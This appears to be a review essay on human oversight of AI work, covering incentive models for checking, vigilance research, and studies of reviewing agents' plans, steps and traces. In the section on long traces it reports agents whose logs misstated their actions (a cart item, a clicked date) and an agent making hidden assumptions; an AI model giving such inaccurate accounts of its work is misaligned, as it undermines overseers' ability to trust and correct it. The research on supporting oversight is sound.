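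Different experiments could separate these explanations. To test whether expectations explain the label's effect, an experimenter could tell every group that about a third of the author's documents contain errors. If the label still changed how many errors people caught, the reason couldn't be a difference in how many they expected. She could also ask people beforehand which kinds of errors they expected, then check whether they missed other kinds.

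To test for deference, she could have teachers choose a mark before seeing the AI's suggestion. A teacher who gives the work an 8, then lowers it to a 6 on learning that the AI gave it a 5, has deferred to the AI, because the 8 was the teacher's own judgment.

Responsibility is the easiest explanation to test, because an employer could also act on the result. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, but their experiment didn't try this. An experimenter could tell half of the managers reviewing ALEX-3's drafts that they will personally answer for any remaining error, a form of monitoring accountability, and tell the other half nothing about it. Managers reviewing the AI tool's drafts would need to be split the same way. If responsibility is the reason, the message should help more with ALEX-3's drafts than with the tool's, and most of all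 at companies that already list AI on the organization chart.

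## Why do people check less when errors are rare?

If managers checked ALEX-3's drafts less closely because they expected fewer errors, they may have been acting sensibly. Checking takes time, and the fewer errors there are, the less often a check finds one. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. But a reviewer who isn't bored might also check less, because checking is no longer worth the time.

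### When a check is worth making

Suppose the clinic coordinator considers only what he himself stands to gain or lose. Checking a schedule pays if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the schedule contains an error, d is the chance that a check catches it, L is his loss if it slips through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an error that slips through does him $100 worth of harm, through awkward phone calls and a worse standing with his manager. A check takes $1 worth of his time and catches 60% of errors. Checking is then worth his time only if more than about 1.7% of schedules are wrong, because 1 ÷ (0.6 × 100) is about 0.017.

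| Schedules with an error | Value of a check to the coordinator | Is it worth $1? | Schedules he must check, on average, to catch one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.00 | Yes | 17 |
| 2% | $1.20 | Barely | 83 |
| 1% | $0.60 | No | 167 |
| 0.1% | $0.06 | No | 1,667 |

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this calculation, in which a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. L is then how much more success is worth to the worker than failure, multiplied by his chance of succeeding by hand, minus the effort of redoing the task. So a reviewer who expects a tedious repair has less reason to look for errors. This might partly explain why people flagged fewer emissions figures when they had to supply the corrections.

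The worker in this model has no biases and judges the AI's accuracy correctly, but what is best for him can still be bad for his employer. For example, an error might cost the clinic $2,000 but the coordinator only $100. With an assistant that gets 2% of schedules wrong, he checks them all and 0.8% go out with an error. The clinic then buys a better assistant that gets only 1% wrong. He stops checking, so the share that go out with an error rises to 1%.

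The coordinator's average cost per schedule, counting both checking and errors, falls from $1.80 to $1.00. But the clinic's cost rises from $17 to $20, even if it pays for his checking time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also models workers who choose their own effort, and finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity when the AI is unreliable.

Checking less isn't always a mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who, given a better AI, spend less effort on each project and complete more projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as the AI improves. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range of AI ability, a better AI leads to worse results. If they underrate it, they still gain from a better AI, but less.

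The coordinator also has to act on his estimate of p. If 5% of schedules are wrong but he thinks only 1% are, he will skip checks that are worth $3 each to him.

Some work costs more than $1 to check. A reviewer may have to redo the analysis in a long report to find out whether its conclusion is right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the choice between accepting an AI's answer and solving the problem oneself. By its formula, a person who is more accurate than the AI will still accept its answer if their advantage in accuracy is smaller than the cost of the effort divided by the value of being right. For example, if solving the problem takes $4 of effort and a right answer is worth $100, someone who is 93% accurate would accept the answer of an AI that is 90% accurate, because the extra accuracy is worth only $3.

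### Why paying for accurate work gets expensive

The clinic could try to make checking worthwhile by paying for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes harder as AI improves, and called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. Their model works as follows:

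1. The AI produces a wrong output with probability p.
2. The reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, from 0 (submitting whatever the AI produced) to 1. The effort costs him c(e), and the employer can't see it.
3. If the output is wrong, he finds and corrects the error with probability q(e). More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less.
4. The work he submits is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).
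5. The employer sees only whether submitted work is right, and pays accordingly.
6. The reviewer knows all this and chooses the effort that gives him the highest expected pay after subtracting c(e).

If he earns R for each correct output, he increases his effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little extra effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that effort adds to his burden. Extra effort benefits him only when the AI is wrong, so its expected benefit is proportional to p. If errors become ten times rarer, R has to be ten times larger to keep his effort the same.

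Suppose 0.1% of the clinic's schedules are wrong and the coordinator loses nothing personally when he misses an error. Checking a schedule raises the chance that it is right by 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.06 percentage points. To make that improvement worth $1 to him, the clinic would have to pay him about $1,667 for every correct schedule, even though 99.9% of them would have been correct without a check.

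More complicated pay schemes don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on whether submitted work is right, and better results earn more, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. The same is true of spot checks on a random sample of ordinary work, because the AI will have been right about nearly all of the sample too. But the minimum pay they prove necessary can grow much more slowly under complicated schemes. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, this minimum rises a hundredfold for a fixed payment per correct output, but only doubles in the general case if the reviewer doesn't mind risk.

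The proof doesn't cover a bonus for each *error caught*, because that bonus pays nothing when the AI was right. It still has to grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the coordinator has a 0.06% chance of earning the bonus each time he checks, so it must again be about $1,667 to make a $1 check worthwhile. But the clinic would pay it only about once in every 1,667 schedules, an average of $1 per schedule.

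These bonuses could cost more than they seem to, because a coordinator who checks 50 schedules a day would wait about 33 working days for each one, and many people would want extra pay to accept such an irregular income. The clinic would also have to confirm that each error was real and that the coordinator hadn't caused it himself, since a $1,667 bonus would make that tempting.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the work and paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI rarely errs on its own. If the clinic planted errors in 2% of schedules, a bonus of about $83 would be enough, and the coordinator would earn one every couple of days. The clinic could also use the planted errors to measure his catch rate.

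If reviewers can recognise the planted errors, they will look only for those, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and someone later corrected. In their simulations, the scheme cut the cost of collecting accurate data by 70% to 80%, but the simulated workers chose their effort as the model assumes, and real reviewers might respond differently.

If the clinic can see whether the coordinator compared the schedule with the doctor's request, it could reward him for each comparison. This would cost $1 per check, however rare errors became. Monitoring accountability is similar because a manager can ask him to explain how he checked a schedule even if it turned out to be correct. But he could earn the reward by opening the request without comparing it with the schedule.

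Employers may decide that none of this is worth the money. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three responses that can be rational given the paradox: delaying advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people more engaged. It also describes a more attractive option, an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others.

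The checking inequality shows why it helps when errors are predictable. Suppose 1% of schedules are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, no check is worth the coordinator's time. If they all occur in the 10% of schedules that involve a special request, 10% of those schedules are wrong, and checking one is worth $6. If the coordinator checked only those, he would catch 60% of all errors with a tenth of the effort of checking every schedule.

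Gans (2026) points out in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that people need to know how reliable an AI is on the task in front of them but usually see only rough signs of its overall quality.

### Choosing not to check and failing to notice

A reviewer may also miss rare errors even when trying hard to find them. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They noticed fewer of the jumps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

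People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

These results reflect people's choices as well as their limits, so they overlap with the checking inequality. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people mainly adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target, rather than becoming less sensitive. A stricter criterion often makes sense when targets are rare, but it can be dangerous in baggage screening, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

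The effort of checking isn't fixed either. A coordinator who has read schedules for three hours may find each check more tiring, which raises c. If he also catches fewer errors when tired, d falls. If d fell from 60% to 30%, his break-even error rate would double to about 3.3%, and he would have good reason to skip checks that were worth making that morning. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long-term use of AI also erodes the abilities needed for oversight, which would lower d permanently.

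The 1993 flight simulator study doesn't show which explanation is right. The extra jobs divided the volunteers' attention, but they also meant that each look at the engine gauges took time away from other work, so looking less often may have been a reasonable choice.

A better test would record both whether reviewers looked and what they found. An experimenter could give everyone the same few hundred schedules with the same errors, but tell some reviewers to expect an error in one schedule in 20 and others to expect one in 200. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, those who expect fewer errors should open the doctor's request less often from the start. A larger bonus should make them open it more often.

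If the problem is attention, reviewers should keep opening the request but miss more of the conflicts as the session goes on, whatever error rate they were told to expect. A rest should then help more than a bonus. The results might still be ambiguous, because people who open the request can choose to read it carelessly. If a bonus quickly restored their catch rate, they had probably chosen to read carelessly.

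Such an experiment should use office documents, since the older results may not carry over to them. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, but a schedule stays on the screen until the coordinator is ready to approve it.

### How people respond to a better AI

In an early experiment, reported in a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a better AI. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI. The others used one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and knew beforehand which kind they had. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which wasn't obvious from the applications.

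Dell'Acqua warns that people can stop paying attention when they use a high-quality AI, which he calls "falling asleep at the wheel". In his study, recruiters with a 75% accurate AI outperformed those with an 85% accurate one. Those with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to select its preferred candidate automatically.

This supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the quality they expect. But these two AIs were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases, so we can learn little about rare errors from comparing them. With the coordinator's values of d and L, this difference in error rates would change a rational reviewer's decision only if a check cost between $9 and $15. Judging a job application carefully might well cost that much, but comparing a schedule with a short request would not.

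The recruiters also knew how good their AI was. People who have to work this out for themselves may not adjust as well. Early errors made no meaningful difference in the emissions-table study. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI for classifying heart sounds became less accurate, and only 12.5% of physicians mentioned the change without being asked.

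People can put less effort into checking an AI without deferring to it more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, but also gave those predictions too little weight. They attribute the low weight mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information.

### Beliefs carried from one task to another

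An AI office assistant may write emails, plan trips and book appointments, but be good at only some of these. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge each ability separately. The 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same within each one. In each of the 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. The researchers also tracked how accurate participants thought the AI was.

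Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this relationship may reflect general optimism about AI, because people who were more inclined to trust automation also started with higher expectations.

When errors are rare, a small change in the expected error rate can determine whether someone checks. Suppose a coordinator normally expects 5% of an AI assistant's schedules to be wrong. If the assistant's excellent emails lower his estimate to 1%, he will stop checking the schedules, even though he has learned nothing about them.

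As participants gained experience with the new task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the rate given by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence). Suppose the coordinator believes the assistant is 90% accurate, as firmly as if he had seen it get 18 of 20 schedules right. If it then gets only five of the next ten right, his estimate should fall to 23 out of 30, or about 77%. At half the rate, it would fall to about 83%.

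These beliefs strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's output. The article is less clear about the effect of people's confidence in their own ability. According to the abstract, confidence reduced reliance on the AI even when beliefs about accuracy were held constant, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict reliance once beliefs were taken into account.

Learning is probably harder in an office, where a reviewer who doesn't check may never hear about the errors he lets through. Qi and Wang mention a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are. A reviewer who wrongly believes that errors are rare will check less, find fewer errors, and take that as evidence that he was right.

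### Paying people to be right

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how money affects people's response to wrong advice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so relying on it couldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

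In the first two experiments, which offered no reward for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly.

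| How the AI's advice appeared | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with a reminder of the payment at each question | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped people who had access to the AI, but they still did much worse than people without it. In the two experiments that repeated the payment rule at every question, payment closed about a third of the gap. In the other experiment, the gap hardly changed, because payment also helped people without AI. When advice was optional, paid participants asked for it less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. They declined to answer at most 8% of the questions when AI was available, compared with 21% to 41% when it wasn't.

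Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. The improvement with payment suggests that some people could have done better all along. But unwillingness doesn't explain the remaining errors very well, because many participants seem to have believed the AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to AI were 74% confident in their answers on average, although only 17% were correct. Someone who is 74% confident can expect to gain nearly five cents by answering and nothing by declining, so payment gave most of them little reason to decline.

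This may also help explain why the bonus in the emissions-table study didn't improve accuracy. A reviewer who greatly underestimates p may think a check isn't worth making even with a bonus.

The film questions were trivia, not operational work, and participants had no document to check the answers against. They could have searched elsewhere, but the researchers didn't record whether they did. The coordinator has the doctor's request, so a payment that persuaded him to open it might help him much more than it helped people trying to remember a film. The AI's errors were also common. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people become as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI's advice is usually right.

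## Can people catch the errors of agents that work in many steps?

Until now the coordinator has mostly reviewed finished schedules, which took effect only after he approved them. Suppose the clinic gives him an agent and he asks it to free up a short break for the doctor on Thursday. The agent looks up the day's appointments, moves some of them and texts the patients their new times.

An agent can go wrong in its plan, in an assumption it doesn't mention, or in a single action. A person can look for errors by reviewing the plan before the agent starts, each step as it happens, or the final result together with the trace (the record of the agent's steps). Each kind of review works better for some errors than for others.

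| Error | Plan review | Step review | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has no step for phoning patients without a mobile number | Visible if he thinks about those patients | Easy to miss, because the step never comes up | Visible if he asks who hasn't heard |
| The agent assumes that a "short break" means five minutes | Visible only if the plan gives the length | Visible when the agent books the break | Visible, perhaps among many other details |
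| The agent opens the wrong Thursday | Not visible yet | Visible | Visible, but the texts have gone out |

He can move an appointment back in seconds, but he can't unsend a text.

### Reviewing the plan and the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared plan review with step review. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

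The agent first wrote a numbered plan. Half of the participants could add, delete, edit or split its steps, and the rest had to accept it as it was. The agent then carried out the plan one step at a time. Half of each group could approve each action, tell the agent what to change, or choose the action themselves. For the other half, the agent ran without stopping.

Three of the six plans had flaws that were less obvious than a flight to the wrong city would be. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step. The agent performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the customer, but the agent had no action for doing that. In the published example, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

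Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The published averages imply that those who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their answers gave almost no indication of which plans were flawed.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time when no one intervened. But the currency plan always failed unless someone edited it, and about 85% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

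These plans were hard to judge because they looked sensible and covered most of the request. Comparing the currency plan with the request wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the plan included both transactions. Participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often people would catch a plan that plainly contradicts their request.

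Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate on the currency tasks only from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, it lowered the success rate from about 92% among people who had to accept the plan to 78% among those who could change it. Most people used the editing tools (104 of 121 changed at least one plan), so the poor results weren't due to people ignoring them.

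Step review was more useful in the Japan task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 22% of the people who could intervene at each step got a correct result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Most of those who could intervene still got a wrong result, usually after the agent had shown them the itinerary it was choosing.

Reviewing each step couldn't correct the error in the currency task, because participants who noticed that the sale was missing couldn't add a step once the agent had started. To fix this, He and colleagues suggest letting people change the plan and the actions together.

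Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when people could intervene in neither the plan nor the steps, and 56% were correct when they could intervene in both. The difference was not significant. Involvement also didn't help people tell good results from bad. In every group, their trust in the outcome matched the actual outcome about 65% of the time. People who reviewed the plan or the steps were less confident in that stage, and their work was more demanding.

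Even with a sound plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 tasks, nearly always because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use now, so that failure rate is out of date. But someone who approves a plan still hasn't checked the actions that follow.

### Small errors in a long trace

Many people would rather do something else while an agent works and check the result when they return. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this way of working with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a trace of actions and screenshots. The agent has to ask before doing anything irreversible.

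In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save by buying annual passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

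The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. On the aquarium's website, residents have to tick a box to claim their price. But on a children's museum's website that listed every price on one page, the agent assumed that the family did live in Washington. It seems to have made whichever assumption took fewer clicks. Nobody reading only the final figure would have known there was a choice.

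The trace can also be wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, the log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mismatches with other agents. In one case, the list of actions recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Someone who reads only the agent's description of its work would miss both mismatches.

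Some participants noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. Another got five of six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". The second decision may be sensible for someone choosing dinner, so not every uncorrected error is a failure of oversight.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used each summary on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

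Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. That is a poor test, because an agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and then copy the wrong one. A flowchart may make such errors harder to catch by showing the sensible sequence of steps and leaving out the detail that is wrong.

### A faster display that made people too sure

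For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared in a separate list. Users could click on an item to go to the relevant text or screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The article's published averages imply how many errors participants caught and how many correct answers they rejected, though the article doesn't give those counts.

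| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time on errors that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

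The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, since people caught the same number of errors with both displays. They found errors about 15% faster with the new display, but there were so few judgements that the interval for that difference included zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so a clinic could have asked for a second opinion whenever a coordinator felt unsure about an approval. With the redesigned display, people were about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their right ones. People missed only 11 errors with each display, so this result needs repeating with more people.

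The green ticks may be to blame, because the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, and a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

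Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays. People may catch fewer errors in everyday use, since few would redo a task they had given an agent to save time.

### Checks that couldn't reveal the error

A person can check an aquarium price against a page that lists it, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* usually had to produce the evidence of an error themselves, by running the agent's code on an example that would make it fail.

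In one task, the agent wrote code to add up what each member of a business owed. The code should have subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds too. Neither rerunning the example supplied with the task nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the bug. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

The study followed the 71 tasks with a hidden bug through each stage of checking:

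| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The checking addressed a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the bug | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the bug | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

(Programmers fixed two more bugs without a targeted check, which makes 28 in all.)

The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, programmers made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the bug. In another five, they misread the evidence on the screen. Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the bug unresolved.

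The programmers fixed some bugs far more often than others. Nine of 12 fixed the refund bug, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling bug that merged back-to-back classes in the same room. To catch it, they had to ask what should happen when one class ends at 10:00 and another starts at 10:00. The overall figure of 39% is an average over these particular bugs, so it doesn't measure how good programmers are at oversight in general.

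Knowing Python seems to have helped more than having experience with AI agents. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Likewise, a clinic might do better to have someone who knows the appointment book review its agent than someone who likes using agents.

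The programmers also did tasks in which the agent's code failed the required tests and a comment pointed out the fault. They easily identified these visible errors, which may also have made them more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came immediately after a visible error, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

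Comparing the two halves of the session gives better evidence that people can improve. After the first three tasks, programmers learned which of their solutions had worked. They resolved 28% of hidden bugs before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to check (92% before and 91% after), but they recognised the bug more often (31% and 54%). Everyone got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

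### When should an agent stop and ask?

If an agent asks for approval after every step, it wastes the coordinator's time, and he may start approving without reading. If it asks only at the end, an early error may have spoiled all the later steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the best points at which to stop and ask for approval.

Researchers first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as shopping and booking travel. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

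The model needs four inputs for each step:

- the probability that the agent gets the step right
- the time a person needs to confirm that the work so far is correct
- the time a person needs to inspect that step when looking for an error
- the time the agent needs to redo it

The time spent telling the agent what to correct doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it's found.

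For each possible next stopping point, the model adds up the time to confirm the work there, the expected time to find and redo wrong steps, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It then picks the point with the lowest total. The calculation works backwards from the end of the task because there is always a check there.

In an example task with two steps, the clinic's agent first moves appointments in the calendar, then writes text messages for the coordinator to approve. The coordinator needs 10 seconds to confirm the work and 5 seconds to inspect a step, and the agent needs 60 seconds to redo a step. The only question is whether the agent should also stop after the calendar step.

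| What happens | Extra time for the early check | Time it saves |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar step is wrong | None | 60 seconds, because the agent hasn't yet written texts that it would have to redo |
| The calendar is right but the texts are wrong | 10 seconds | 5 seconds, because he needn't inspect the calendar step again |
| Both are right | 10 seconds | None |

The early check adds no time in the first row because he would have had to make one check to discover the error anyway. If each step is right with probability p, and c, d and r are the times for confirming, inspecting and redoing, the agent should stop early when

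(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − p) × d > p × c

If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the early check adds an average of 9 seconds and saves about 6.5, so the agent should carry on. At 80%, the check adds 8 seconds and saves 12.8, so the agent should stop and ask.

In longer tasks, an early error can spoil many more steps, so it is worth stopping to check even a more reliable agent. Still, fewer checks are worthwhile as the agent improves. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when it got 99% right. At 99%, the agent would still make at least one error in about 15% of such tasks.

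### Actions that can't be undone

The result changes if the clinic's agent sends the texts instead of leaving them for approval. Suppose a wrong calendar would then mean half an hour of phoning patients. Stopping for the same 10-second check before the texts go out is worthwhile if the calendar step is wrong more than about once in 180 times.

The coordinator would also need to see the messages before the agent sends them. In the model, checks come after steps, which is too late to stop a text to the wrong patient. Zhou and colleagues recognise that errors can do harm besides wasting time, and suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Magentic-UI similarly asks before irreversible actions, though some of its users wanted to propose an alternative, not just accept or reject the action.

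A more basic limitation is the model's assumption that people always recognise an error when they check. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. In three of those five, they saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

A missed error could also make later checks less useful. Once someone has confirmed a step, the model treats everything before it as correct and searches only the later steps for errors. If the coordinator approves a wrong calendar and later finds a problem with the texts, he would start looking in the wrong place.

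### Did the extra checks catch more errors?

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people recruited from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. These six trials each contained one preset error, and a seventh had none.

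Intermediate checks reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most of the saving came from having less work to redo. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checks.

In simulations, the model's schedule did only slightly better than checks placed at random, as long as there were about the right number of them. The comparison with a single check at the end therefore doesn't show that the exact schedule matters much. The preset agents got only 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so the savings would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent.

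The experiment measured time and preference, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the preset errors people found or how many tasks ended correctly. In the survey afterwards, 81% agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but that is their opinion. Participants also met an error in six of seven trials, so they had far more reason to look for one than someone whose agent usually gets things right.

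Each confirmation took 38% less time on average with the intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to people having fewer steps to think about, which is plausible. But people would also have been quicker if they had begun to approve without looking closely. To tell which happened, an experimenter would need to count the errors that remained when people approved the finished task.

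## Which changes to the interface help people catch errors?

Extra stopping points give the clinic coordinator more chances to look at an agent's work, but they don't help him decide what to look for. Designers have tried asking people questions before they approve, hiding the AI's answer for a while, marking doubtful passages, and having an AI help with the check. Judging any of these changes requires knowing the false alarm rate and the time taken as well as the catch rate.

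### Questions that people must answer first

Cognitive forcing features make people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's output. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, some people had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or request it. This group followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

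Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-made plans. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and the draft based on it for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), which carried over into the drafts. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether participants had identified the error in their feedback, or correctly reported none.

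One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People with the assumptions prompt accepted roughly 15 to 20 percentage points less of the faulty work than people with the what-if prompt, judging by the published test statistics. They also rejected correct work less often than any other group, though the differences in false alarms weren't significant. But for a clinic deciding whether to use a prompt at all, the relevant comparison is with the "Proceed" button, which had no prompt, and none of the prompts differed significantly from it in accuracy, missed errors or false alarms.

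The article's appendix conflicts with its main text. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the appendix gives accuracy as 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, the reverse of the order in the main text. It also reports that people did better on the tasks with errors, whereas the main text reports that they did worse. The most likely explanation is that the appendix's percentages are the shares of judgements that were wrong.

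| Group | People | Wrong judgements, on this reading | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if prompt | 50 | 58% | 42% |

If so, the assumptions prompt raised accuracy by 19 points over no prompt, a large gain. It is unclear whether that gain is real, because the appendix gives two p-values for the same comparison (0.002, and 0.33 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The prompt looks promising, but someone needs to repeat the experiment.

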